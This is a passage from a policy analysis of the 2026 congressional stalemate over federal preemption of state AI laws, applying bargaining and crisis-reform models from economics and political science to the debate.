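Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in May 2026, "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." He offered no data in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), but his reasoning is plausible because every state that passes a law gains officials who want to defend it. State laws also make it easier for safety advocates to wait.

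Some of the evidence supports Jung. Connecticut's legislature passed a bipartisan AI bill on 1 May 2026. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led work on state AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter the House in January 2027. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Supporters of preemption have been offering more in return for it since 2025.

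Other facts count against Jung's claim. Preemption's worst defeat, the 99–1 vote, came before California had a frontier law. State laws also don't accumulate steadily, as Colorado's retreat and the failure of Utah's frontier bill show. And more state laws give developers a stronger reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single rulebook. Jung is probably right about full preemption, because more people now have a state law to protect. His claim is weaker for a trade that includes strong federal duties, because Congress has never voted on such a trade and nobody knows how much support it had to begin with.

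### Waiting in order to learn

Some legislators may accept the downsides of delay because they want to know more before they act. Economists have studied when waiting to learn more makes sense, but most of their models concern how fast society should adopt AI. Delay in Congress does not slow adoption, because companies can keep releasing AI models at the pace they choose.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. They assume that society learns by waiting, however widely it uses the technology, and that each year without a disaster makes one less likely. For example,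 if the initial chance that a disaster will ever come is 20%, and a disaster that is coming has a 10% chance of arriving each year, ten years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8%.

Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with AI. If a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back, the damage exceeds its output by 100 a year, and this net loss grows as fast as the technology. Suppose also that the chance of being unable to switch back is one half, the discount rate is 5% and the old technology does not grow. With the same 10% arrival rate, the sector should adopt AI only once the chance of a disaster falls below 7.5% if AI grows by 2% a year, and below 3.3% if it grows by 4%. Adoption should therefore be more cautious when AI improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Private firms adopt too early because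 they bear only part of that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators who cannot set a separate tax for each sector may do well to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms show up only when people use AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner. In his two-period model, full use brings a benefit b per period, and if AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and gives the second period weight δ.

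If she can withdraw AI after seeing harm, she should adopt it fully in the first period as long as

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he starts from give a plus. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be b/d, or 25%. At a belief of 30%, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 from being able to continue only if AI proves safe.

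The advice changes if adoption cannot be reversed. In the same example, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% should start at about 69% of full adoption instead of all of it, because she can learn more before adopting further. A planner who puts the chance at 26% would not adopt at all if she could learn nothing, but she should start at about 47% to find out whether the technology is harmful.

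Gans's case for speed fits job losses or misinformation better than the catastrophes that the frontier bills address. If d is 100 times b instead of 4 times, the limit for reversible adoption falls from 39% to 1.9%, and a catastrophe may not be reversible at all. Testers can also find some dangers before release, for example by checking in a laboratory whether a model helps to design a weapon. This is closer to learning as Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, although Gans warns that laboratory tests can miss how people's behaviour changes once a product is widely used.

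Neither model gives Congress a good reason to postpone every rule. Doing nothing lets companies adopt AI too fast under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions. Fast adoption is worthwhile under Gans's assumptions only if policymakers notice the harm and can respond to it. A duty to report incidents would help them notice, so a legislator who agrees with Gans should want that duty early, even if he wants to hold off on stricter rules.

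Companies also know things about their models that regulators do not. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must decide whether to approve an innovation when only the firms developing it know its effects. Competition makes it harder for her to get this information from them, and she becomes less likely to approve the innovation as the number of firms rises and the innovation becomes more valuable. Several companies are competing to build frontier models, so legislators may wait a long time for the industry to tell them about the risks. Outside audits would make legislators less dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

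### The race against the industry's influence

Legislators may also lose the ability to act on what they learn. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees with Gans that people learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it. He adds that a growing industry gains political influence, which it can use to block the rules that policymakers eventually decide they want. He says this influence depends on how many votes the industry's workers and suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and whether its voters live where elections are close.

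Callander makes the argument without numbers, but a hypothetical example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose legislators need three years to learn what to do. The industry starts with half the influence it needs to block a law, and its influence grows by 40% a year. It can block a law after about two years, before legislators are ready. Halving its growth rate to 20% would give them 3.8 years. But if legislators learn by watching the industry grow, and slower growth halves the speed at which they learn, they would need six years and would again be too late.

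He suggests that Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency early, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. The 60-vote rule would then help protect the agency from later political pressure. He also suggests that Congress could keep the sources of influence apart, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most workers. Companies would then lobby against each other, which might reveal useful information.

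The 2026 elections fit part of this account. AI companies and investors had plenty of money, but two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The industry was also divided, and Anthropic paid for the campaign against Leading the Future. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an Intercept finding that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. An industry that most voters distrust can still block a bill, because under the Senate's 60-vote rule it needs only 41 senators. The same rule would protect Callander's agency once it existed, but for now it makes the agency harder to create.

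The four papers give conflicting advice because they start from different assumptions:

| | How policymakers learn | Can they undo a mistake? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, whatever the level of use | Only in some sectors | Adopt slowly, and more slowly if AI improves fast |
| Gans | By seeing AI in use | He compares both cases | Adopt fast if they can, and partially if they cannot |
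| Callander and Li | From firms that know more than they do | They decide before approval | Expect to learn less when more firms compete |
| Callander | By seeing AI in use | Less and less, as the industry gains influence | Set up the authority to regulate early |

The sharpest conflict is between Gans and Callander. Both think policymakers learn about an AI system's harms from its use, but Gans leaves politics out. If a future Congress could not withdraw a harmful system because its makers had become too powerful, adoption would be irreversible in practice, and Gans's own model would then imply that adoption should start more slowly.

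### The lead over China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that waiting does no harm, because regulation would let China overtake the United States. In 2025, Senator Cruz said that the country should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state rules could weaken national security. Google cited the same competition in arguing for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. The argument can therefore support either no law or a single national one.

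Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the case against regulation rests on three assumptions, all of which he disputes: that a lead gained through speed would last, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for Chinese companies.

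Abiri also points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri thinks a country that races without safeguards makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for its enemies too.

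Abiri's evidence is uneven. The ranking data stop in February 2025, so they leave out the models of 2026, and scores on public tests may converge even when the underlying abilities do not. Faster drug reviews show that Congress can improve a regulator, but drug companies would move faster still with no review. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He also accepts that giving up safeguards might be rational if a single year's lead were decisive.

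The dispute depends largely on how much a law would slow developers. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and would otherwise progress at the same rate. If a law slowed them by 5%, they would lose about 0.6 months of progress each year, and the lead would last ten years. If it slowed them by 25%, the lead would last two. Safety plans and incident reports, which companies already prepare for California, should slow them by about 5% or less. An order to stop work on a model could slow development much more, but only at the company that received it. Competition with China is therefore a reason to limit stop orders and lengthy approvals, but a poor reason to reject disclosure requirements.

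### Which sides would eventually concede

The legislators who negotiated the June 2026 draft fit the war-of-attrition model best. Obernolte accepted federal duties and Trahan accepted a temporary freeze on state laws, so both were willing to give something up to get a law. Developers who already comply with the state frontier laws may also fit, if the federal duties resemble what they already do and a national law would give them some certainty.

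State governments with frontier laws would probably rather keep the status quo, despite the lawsuits, than accept full preemption, which would take power from them. Many safety advocates appear to have the same preference, since they opposed the June draft. On the other side, investors and officials who object to the duties themselves would rather have no federal law than a federal minimum standard that leaves California's rules in place. If these groups decide how the pivotal senators vote, waiting will not end the delay, and the sponsors will have to change the terms.

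Leading the Future's position is harder to determine. Its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI" in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the group supported Obernolte's re-election. The statement and the endorsement suggest that the group wants a law, but it announced its support in May, before Obernolte released a draft with binding duties, so the endorsement does not show that its donors would accept those duties.

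Public statements are weak evidence of how much delay hurts a bloc, because each bloc has reasons to misstate it. A developer who wants sympathy from undecided senators will exaggerate the burden of fifty rulebooks. In front of its opponents, the same developer should play the burden down, since they will hold out longer if they think it is desperate for a deal. Safety advocates have the same problem. If they warn that every month without a law is dangerous, supporters of preemption may conclude that the advocates will soon accept a weak one. The concessions a bloc makes to get a law are better evidence. Examples would be a developer publicly backing a federal bill with floor preemption, or a safety group accepting a three-year freeze on state laws.

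## How ideological conflict differs from a dispute over who pays

A bloc that considers a law wrong may refuse to concede however much the delay hurts it. The war-of-attrition model mostly leaves such blocs out, although its use of the word "polarization" can suggest that it includes them. Alesina and Drazen use the word for α, the share of the new taxes that the loser pays, and call a society highly polarized when α is close to one. Most people use it for a wide gap between beliefs.

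A country can be very polarised in one sense and not at all in the other. Suppose two parties agree that a deficit is ruinous and agree on which taxes would end it, but whichever party concedes will pay 90% of them. This country is very polarised by Alesina and Drazen's measure. In another country, one party thinks the deficit is ruinous and the other thinks it is harmless, but new taxes would fall equally on both parties' voters. Here α is one half, so the country is not polarised by their measure, yet the party that sees no harm has no reason to accept a tax. Alesina and Drazen rule this case out by assuming that ending the deficit benefits everyone.

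Some of their evidence mixes the two kinds of conflict. They cite the economists Nouriel Roubini and Jeffrey Sachs, who found that industrial countries with less cohesive governments ran larger deficits after 1973. The parties in those governments may have disagreed about who should pay, about economic doctrine, or about both. France had both kinds of dispute in the 1930s. Its Conservatives were committed to the gold standard and wanted lower wages and spending cuts, while its Socialists wanted public investment to keep up demand. Dividing the taxes more fairly would not have settled their disagreement over which policy would end the Depression.

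### Where the two kinds of conflict differ

| | Dispute over who pays | Ideological conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Can the sides divide the issue? | Yes, into shares of any size | Often not, if the question is whether government may act at all |
| Do side payments work? | Yes, because money makes up for money | Seldom, unless members trade votes on unrelated issues |
| Do both sides dislike the status quo? | Yes, once it hurts both enough | Not always: one side may prefer it to any law on offer |
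| Do they agree on the facts? | Broadly | Often not |

The debate over frontier AI rules has features of both an ideological conflict and a dispute over who pays. The sponsors of the federal bills have divided preemption by subject and by time. The June draft, for example, would freeze laws about model development for three years. A power to stop a model is harder to divide, though Congress can limit how long each stop order lasts.

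Side payments could win over some opponents. Suppose a federal law is worth 6 to safety advocates and leaves a developer 2 worse off. If the advocates' allies give up 3 of that 6 to fund testing facilities worth 3 to the developer, the advocates still gain 3 and the developer gains 1. The facilities would not satisfy a senator who believes the law will give China the lead in AI. He might still vote for the law in return for help on a farm bill, but without changing his view of the law.

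The facts are in dispute too. Parties fighting over a budget can read the same debt figure, but no such figure exists for the danger from frontier models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press, while President Trump has called the fears a hoax. Two parties can split a tax of 10 by paying 5 each, but if one legislator thinks the risk is 25% and another thinks it is zero, neither has a reason to vote as though it were 12.5%.

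A pivot who prefers the status quo can block a law directly. But ideological differences can also stop two sides from passing a law that both would welcome today. Bargaining theorists have described several ways this happens.

### When today's law becomes tomorrow's default

A law usually stays in force until legislators agree to change it, so members who vote for one are also choosing the status quo for the next round of bargaining. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, showed that this makes legislators disagree more often than their current preferences alone would.

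Suppose a duty to admit auditors is worth +2 to a party this year. Next year it is equally likely to be worth +2 again or −8. The bad case might be a new administration that uses the audits to harass companies. On average, next year is worth −3. If the other party would block repeal, a permanent law is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the party votes against a rule it wants today. It would vote for a law that expires after one year, which is worth +2.

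The permanent law is unattractive because the other party is expected to block its repeal. A party that could repeal the law on its own would keep it only in the good case, so the law would be worth 2 + 1 = 3. If the other party blocks repeal with probability q, the law is worth 3 − 4q, and the party should support it when q is below 75%.

Both sides reason this way, and each makes the other more defensive. A party that expects a repealed law to be hard to restore will defend it even in years when it does little good. Its opponents, seeing this, become more reluctant to pass the law in the first place. In an example from the working version, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), both players favour the same policy on average. Their current preferences clash in 34% of periods, but they vote against each other more than twice as often. If players care enough about the future, they may never agree on anything,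 even when their preferences are very similar.

Whether a legislator supports new rules depends on his position relative to the people he bargains with. A senator who wants moderate AI rules will defend the absence of rules if everyone else in the negotiation wants strict ones, because any law he accepts will be hard for him to loosen later. The effect disappears if a single legislator can change policy alone, and it grows as more people have to consent. It should therefore be strong in Congress, which has two chambers, a 60-vote threshold and a presidential veto.

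The model allows only two policies, so its legislators cannot write a compromise or attach a sunset clause. Even so, the carry-over effect cannot be the whole objection to preemption, because the 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June opposed a freeze that was due to expire after three years. Some may have doubted that it would expire, but many probably objected to losing their powers for even that long.

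### Stubborn bargainers and their imitators

Some legislators will not compromise on a matter of principle. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models how a small chance of meeting such a person changes everyone else's behaviour. Two sides bargain over the gain from an agreement, and each may be a stubborn type that always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A reasonable bargainer can pretend to be stubborn by making the same demand. If she offers anything softer, she reveals that she is reasonable, and when the sides can make offers often, she soon has to accept her rival's demand. The two sides therefore end up in a war of attrition, even if each knows exactly how much the other loses from delay.

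Suppose two blocs each demand 60% of the gain from a federal AI law. Each has a 10% chance of being stubborn, and an agreement loses value at a rate of 20% a year. A bloc that concedes gets the remaining 40%, so it loses 8 points a year by waiting. If its rival concedes first, it gets 20 points more. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the rival concedes at a rate of at least 8/20, or 40% a year. In equilibrium, both blocs concede at exactly this rate. A law passes within a year in about 55% of cases. If there is still no law after four years, the chance that a given bloc is stubborn has risen from 10% to about 50%.

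Reputation has a large effect on who wins. If one bloc's chance of being stubborn were 5% instead of 10%, that bloc would give in on the first day half the time. Delay disappears from the model only as stubborn types become very rare. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested the theory in a laboratory by adding stubborn bargainers to the game, and the subjects did imitate them.

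Ideological conflict can prolong a dispute over who pays, because when a few members refuse on principle, colleagues who only want better terms can pretend to do the same. The White House called a Utah frontier bill "unfixable", and Representative Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs said that the June draft could not be a basis for dialogue. Someone refusing on principle and someone seeking better terms would both have written those words. A month after its Utah letter, the White House asked for a national standard, which shows that it would accept some law, but not that it would accept duties like those in Utah's bill.

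### Waiting to be proved right

Advocates of strict rules and sceptics may both prefer to wait because each side expects another year of evidence to persuade the other. The advocates expect more accidents, and the sceptics expect no catastrophe. This can happen even if neither side has private information or likes conflict. Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* explains delay by this kind of difference in beliefs. His bargainers disagree about their own bargaining power, but he notes that the argument extends to disagreement about the value of a deal or about what each side gets without one.

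In each round of his model, chance decides which side makes an offer, and the side that makes it has an advantage. Suppose bloc A expects to make 60% of the offers and bloc B expects to make 80%. They cannot both be right, because the shares add up to 140%. Suppose also that a deal loses 2% of its value with each round of delay. If each bloc holds its belief as loosely as if it had seen only five earlier rounds, they will let three rounds pass and agree in the fourth, when the deal has lost about 6% of its value. If each holds its belief as firmly as if it had seen fifty rounds, they will agree immediately.

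The blocs with firm beliefs are just as overconfident, but each knows that the other will not change its mind soon, so it gains nothing by waiting. The blocs with loose beliefs wait because they expect their rival to learn from the next few rounds that it is wrong. They settle when learning slows, even though their two estimates still add up to 125%. Yildiz concluded that excessive optimism causes long delays only when the sides expect to learn.

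Legislators may wait because they are unsure about AI and want to learn more, as some may have done in 2023. In Yildiz's account, by contrast, each side is fairly confident and is waiting for the other to learn. Either kind of legislator could request more studies, so such a request is weak evidence of an open mind.

Elections give optimists another reason to wait. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, by Simsek and Yildiz, models sides whose bargaining power changes only at important events, and who may each expect the next event to help them. Suppose the winner of an election will get 80% of the gain from a law and the loser 20%, and each party gives itself a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 56% of the gain (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), so together they expect 112%. If waiting for the election reduces the gain by 5%, they still expect about 106% of what the law would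 bring today, and no division today can satisfy both. If waiting reduces it by 15%, they expect about 95%, and they can agree.

A deadline can also delay agreement between optimistic negotiators. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reviews models in which they wait until just before the deadline to agree. Bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, so if these models apply, a lack of progress in spring is weak evidence about whether the sides will settle in December.

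### Refusal staged for voters

In the models so far, politicians care about the law itself, but they may also care about how a refusal looks. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, consider a Congress that offers the president a bill, which he can sign or veto while voters watch. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, but the voters do not. A veto can make the president look more extreme than voters had thought, so Congress may choose a bill because vetoing it would have that effect.

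Suppose the majority in Congress can send the president a mild bill that he would sign and that is worth 4 to the majority and 1 to him. It could instead send a strict bill that he would veto, and the veto would be worth 5 to the majority at the next election. The majority sends the strict bill to get a campaign issue, and no law passes, although both sides prefer the mild bill to no law. If the veto were worth only 3, the majority would send the mild bill.

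The published version, *The politics of blame* (2001), stresses that the uninformed audience alone can cause this loss. It also tests the model's prediction that a president's approval rating falls after a veto. If the rating does fall, the majority has a reason to provoke vetoes even when everyone in Washington knows what could pass.

From January 2027, Democrats will have the majorities needed to stage such a fight over AI, but a bill will need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and reach the president's desk. Unless some Republicans want to embarrass their president, the fight is more likely to end with a filibuster blocking a House bill in the Senate.

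### Four divisions over AI

Both parties are divided over federal and state power. Broadband Breakfast reported that Democrats and some Republicans in Trump's own movement opposed his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's frontier bill, signed the June letter against the federal freeze. He and a Vermont Democrat lead a national group of young state lawmakers on AI policy. Legislators like him may defend state power on principle, but it also protects their own bills, and the two motives are hard to separate.

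A second division concerns competition with China. Trump considers the AI industry vital to global competition and to the stock market. But rivalry with China does not always favour American companies. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties then supported tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Many members who want to beat China therefore accept rules that reduce American companies' sales. They disagree with advocates of precaution partly about which rules would make the United States lose its lead.

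Among Republicans, populists who distrust large technology companies are at odds with the industry's allies. Fiefia's bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent before it died in the state senate. Four months after the White House sent its letter opposing the bill, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. Primary voters had other reasons for their choice, but the White House's opposition to his best-known bill was evidently not enough to defeat him. In the interview *The political economy of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht described the industry's alliance with the right as strong at that time but often born of "backlash and frustration", and he was not certain it would last.

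Democrats mostly agree that Congress should regulate AI but disagree about how. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes some as seeking compromise and others as pushing for sweeping regulation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists disputes over licensing, liability and taxation, and one proposal to charter AI companies the way the federal government charters banks. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system does harm that would be unlawful if a person did it. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, has called for a pause in AI development.

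Most of these Democratic proposals are compatible, so leaders could combine several in one bill. That would keep their own party united but might lose the Republican votes they need. A Republican who would accept an audit may reject a bill that also contains a new tax and a right to sue.

### Whether AI is a left–right issue

Democrats and Republicans differ widely on AI regulation, but most people in each party think the government has done too little to regulate AI. If AI safety were an ordinary left–right issue, most Democrats would want more regulation and most Republicans would not. Hendrix reports that in an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

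The question was broad, however. Respondents could say that the government had done too little because they worried about children's chatbots, because they feared a catastrophe, or because they wanted Congress to override fifty state laws and considered that a missing federal regulation. Their answer would not show what they thought of outside audits or preemption.

Voters' priorities are just as hard to interpret. In an exit poll for the 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined two subjects, and a voter who wanted more data centres could have given the same answer as one who wanted fewer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which suggests that many of them were thinking about local electricity and land.

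The recorded votes do not follow party lines either. The Senate rejected the state-law moratorium by 99 to 1 and voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on permits and data-centre energy costs. With 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats in the chamber, at least 26 Republicans and 20 Democrats must have voted to advance it. But neither vote was about duties for frontier developers, and a vote on those duties might still divide the parties.

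Joint bills are further evidence against a simple party split. Three members of each party backed the June draft, and a Republican and two Democrats are leading the new House caucus on AI safety. In September, Saxena quoted Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, as saying, "We need to get Jay's legislation done," referring to Jay Obernolte. But these members volunteered for this work, and a few dozen enthusiasts from both parties can write bills together even if most of their colleagues would follow party leaders in a floor vote.

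Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, proposed a different dividing line, between people who trust government to manage the risks of AI and people who fear that rules would stifle innovation and protect large companies. The second group included both the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In Congress, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune disagreed over antitrust bills but wrote an AI accountability bill together. Obernolte and the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren both preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one.

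Some of this has held up well. Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating together again in September 2026, and Obernolte's bill assigns oversight to the Commerce Department. But dividing people only by whether they trust regulation does not explain the dispute over preemption. Fiefia trusts Utah to regulate AI and does not want Washington to stop it, while some companies would rather accept one federal rulebook than follow many state ones.

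The strongest recent evidence of a party split is a November Politico report, cited by Lau and colleagues, that Trahan might advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. If the two can no longer agree on the main bipartisan bill, which they wrote together, party may be starting to matter more, but the timing suggests another explanation. Democrats had just won both chambers, so Trahan no longer needed to give up as much to get a bill to the House floor. Her main change was to let states keep stricter laws, which she had given up in June when Republicans controlled the House. A negotiator in a dispute over who pays would also ask for more after gaining power.

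That same month, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, was co-sponsoring a safety proposal that leaves states free to go further, so at least one member of Obernolte's party accepted the term he had not. Obernolte had not yet signed on to the revision, but he had not publicly rejected it either. The report is a reason to doubt that the June bargain will survive, but it is weak evidence that Republicans as a whole now oppose frontier safety rules.

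AI could still become a partisan issue. Leicht warned in 2025 that if AI caused visible harm, Democrats could blame the administration's light regulation and ties to the industry. He thought that if Democrats then appeared to persecute the industry, they might make its alliance with Republicans permanent. Democrats plan to open the new Congress with investigations, several of them into the administration's decisions on chips. Republicans who agree with Democrats about safety may find it harder to say so while defending the president against subpoenas.

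### Signs that tell the conflicts apart

One sign of which kind of dispute it is comes from whether compensation changes votes. If a grant or a cheaper audit wins over an opponent, the expense was probably part of the objection. But a legislator who objects on principle may also take the grant and vote yes because he cares more about something else. One who objects only to the cost may refuse a fair offer to hold out for a better one or to keep a reputation for stubbornness.

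It also helps to look at cases where the burden falls on someone else. A legislator who believes in state power should defend even a state AI law he dislikes. If he defends only the laws that suit his allies, he probably cares more about who gains. Such cases are scarce, and inconsistency does not prove that a belief is insincere, because people often apply firmly held principles unevenly.

How the sides change their terms also helps distinguish the two kinds of conflict. Sides that differ mainly over the burden tend to trade numbers and exceptions, as the House sponsors did when they exchanged a three-year freeze for federal duties. When the disagreement is ideological, each side tends to raise a new objection once the other has met its last one. This sign would have failed in France in the 1920s, when parties in a dispute over taxes held out for years with nearly fixed demands. It can also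 fail the other way, since legislators with a deep ideological disagreement may bargain over details for months to look reasonable.

Disagreements over facts should narrow as evidence comes in. If two senators disagree about whether models can carry out serious cyberattacks, a well-documented attack should bring their estimates closer together. If their votes don't change, they may have cared about something else, but the carry-over effect could also explain it. A senator can accept that the danger is real this year and still vote no because he expects to be unable to repeal the law when the danger passes. His vote on a temporary version of the law would be better evidence of what he believes.

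If a member's refusal is staged, his private and public positions should differ. A member who accepts a clause in negotiations and then attacks it in a campaign advertisement is probably performing for voters. But most accounts of private talks come from aides and lobbyists who have an interest in how the talks appear. The member may also have accepted the clause sincerely and changed his mind after hearing from his constituents.

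## What theory and evidence say about crises and reform

When Representative Liccardo said that Congress was waiting for documented harm, he implied that enough harm would produce a law. Economists and political scientists have examined that idea for decades, mostly in studies of budgets, trade rules and disasters. They disagree about whether a crisis usually speeds up reform and, when it does, how.

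### How a shock could bring a law sooner

*The Benefits of Crisis for Economic Reforms* (Drazen and Grilli, 1991) starts from the war of attrition over taxes, in which groups cannot agree on who should pay. Very high inflation makes waiting worse for these groups, so they settle sooner. The crisis does harm while it lasts, but it can leave people better off overall if it prevents a longer delay. Drazen and Grilli also found that indexing wages to prices delays reform but leaves expected welfare unchanged.

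In the two-bloc example, these effects can cancel out. The two blocs together lose 2.9 on average, over an expected delay of 0.90 years. If a crisis doubles both blocs' costs, they wait half as long at twice the cost, so the combined loss is still 2.9. The loss can fall if the crisis hurts some blocs much more than others. If costs range from 1 to 5 a year instead of 1 to 3, for example, the expected delay is 0.60 years and the combined loss is 2.6. Alesina and colleagues likewise expect a crisis to bring agreement sooner if it weakens one group in particular.

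The political scientist John Kingdon gave a different explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews in Washington in the late 1970s about health and transport policy. He argued that a major change needs a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal, and favourable politics at the same time. These three develop largely independently. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time, and advocates with a proposal ready can get it passed.

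Suppose that in a given month there is a 50% chance that Congress is paying attention to AI accidents, a 40% chance that a finished bill exists, and a 30% chance that leaders and pivotal legislators are willing to act. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 6%. A disaster that makes attention certain raises that chance to only 12%. If a finished bill already exists, the chance after the disaster is 30%.

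Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how groups use disasters. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated on a place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such an event helps groups that want change recruit supporters and reach the press, while groups that benefit from existing policy try to play it down. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that scientists and engineers lobbied for safer buildings to reduce the harm from earthquakes, but no comparable group lobbied about hurricanes.

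After an AI accident, an analyst could use Drazen and Grilli's work to ask which bloc was hurt more, Kingdon's to ask whether a bill was ready, and Birkland's to ask who was organised to use the accident and who was organised to resist. A crisis could meet one of these conditions, such as a bill being ready, and still produce no law.

### When a crisis raises the stake too

A crisis can also give the blocs more to fight over. After a serious AI accident, Congress might write a stricter law and be slower to revise it, so each bloc would care more about whether the law displaced state rules. Since the expected delay depends only on the ratio of the stake to the cost of waiting, a crisis that raises both may not shorten it:

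| What the crisis changes | Stake | Yearly cost of waiting | Expected delay (years) | Combined loss from waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Costs double | 4 | 2 to 6 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| Stake doubles | 8 | 1 to 3 | 1.80 | 5.8 |
| Both double | 8 | 2 to 6 | 0.90 | 5.8 |

If a crisis doubles both the stake and the costs, the blocs wait as long as before and lose twice as much. If it triples the stake but only doubles the costs, the delay lengthens to 1.35 years.

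The pressure may also fade before anyone concedes. Inflation hurts until a government stops it, but public anger about an accident may last only a few months. Suppose an unexpected accident doubles the harm that delay does to both blocs for three months, without changing the stake. The contest then moves as far in those three months as it normally would in six. An accident at the start of a stall raises the chance of a settlement within three months from 30% to 49%. After two years of stalling, it raises the chance from 19% to 33%. These chances are lower because the blocs still waiting by then are the ones that delay harms least.

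### Shocks that people see coming

Alesina and Drazen accepted that an outside change, such as foreign aid or intervention, can make one side concede quickly. But if both sides can see the change coming, they may hold out until it arrives. Suppose a bloc that loses 2 units a year from the delay is about to concede when Congress orders an inquiry into an accident. The bloc thinks there is a 50% chance that the findings will make its rival give in, which would be worth 4 units. The expected gain is 2 units, so the bloc will wait up to a year for the report, and an inquiry meant to speed up a law could delay it.

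Like the French plan, the German programme of November 1923 resembled earlier attempts that had failed, and the Israeli government had rejected many parts of its July 1985 stabilisation plan before it adopted them. Alesina and Drazen concluded that time alone can make a rejected plan acceptable, without any shock. If an accident happens shortly before a law would have passed anyway, observers will tend to credit the accident for the law.

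There is some evidence against a simple version of this idea. Hamann and Prati (2002), as described by Alesina and colleagues, studied countries with inflation above 40% a year and found that stabilisation did not become more likely over time. They suggested that indexation had made inflation easier to bear. The finding doesn't rule out a war of attrition, though, because in the two-bloc example the rate at which a rival concedes also falls over time.

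### What governments did after economic crises

Alesina and colleagues tested the model with yearly data from 1960 to 2003 for a large sample of developed and developing countries. They counted a country as in fiscal crisis if its deficit was at least 4.75% of GDP, the worst quarter of their observations. They compared how deficits changed after crisis years and after other years, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year.

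Deficits fell more after a crisis, and the fall was larger under governments that could more easily overrule their opponents:

| Type of government | Extra fall in the deficit one year after a crisis (percentage points of GDP) |
|---|---:|
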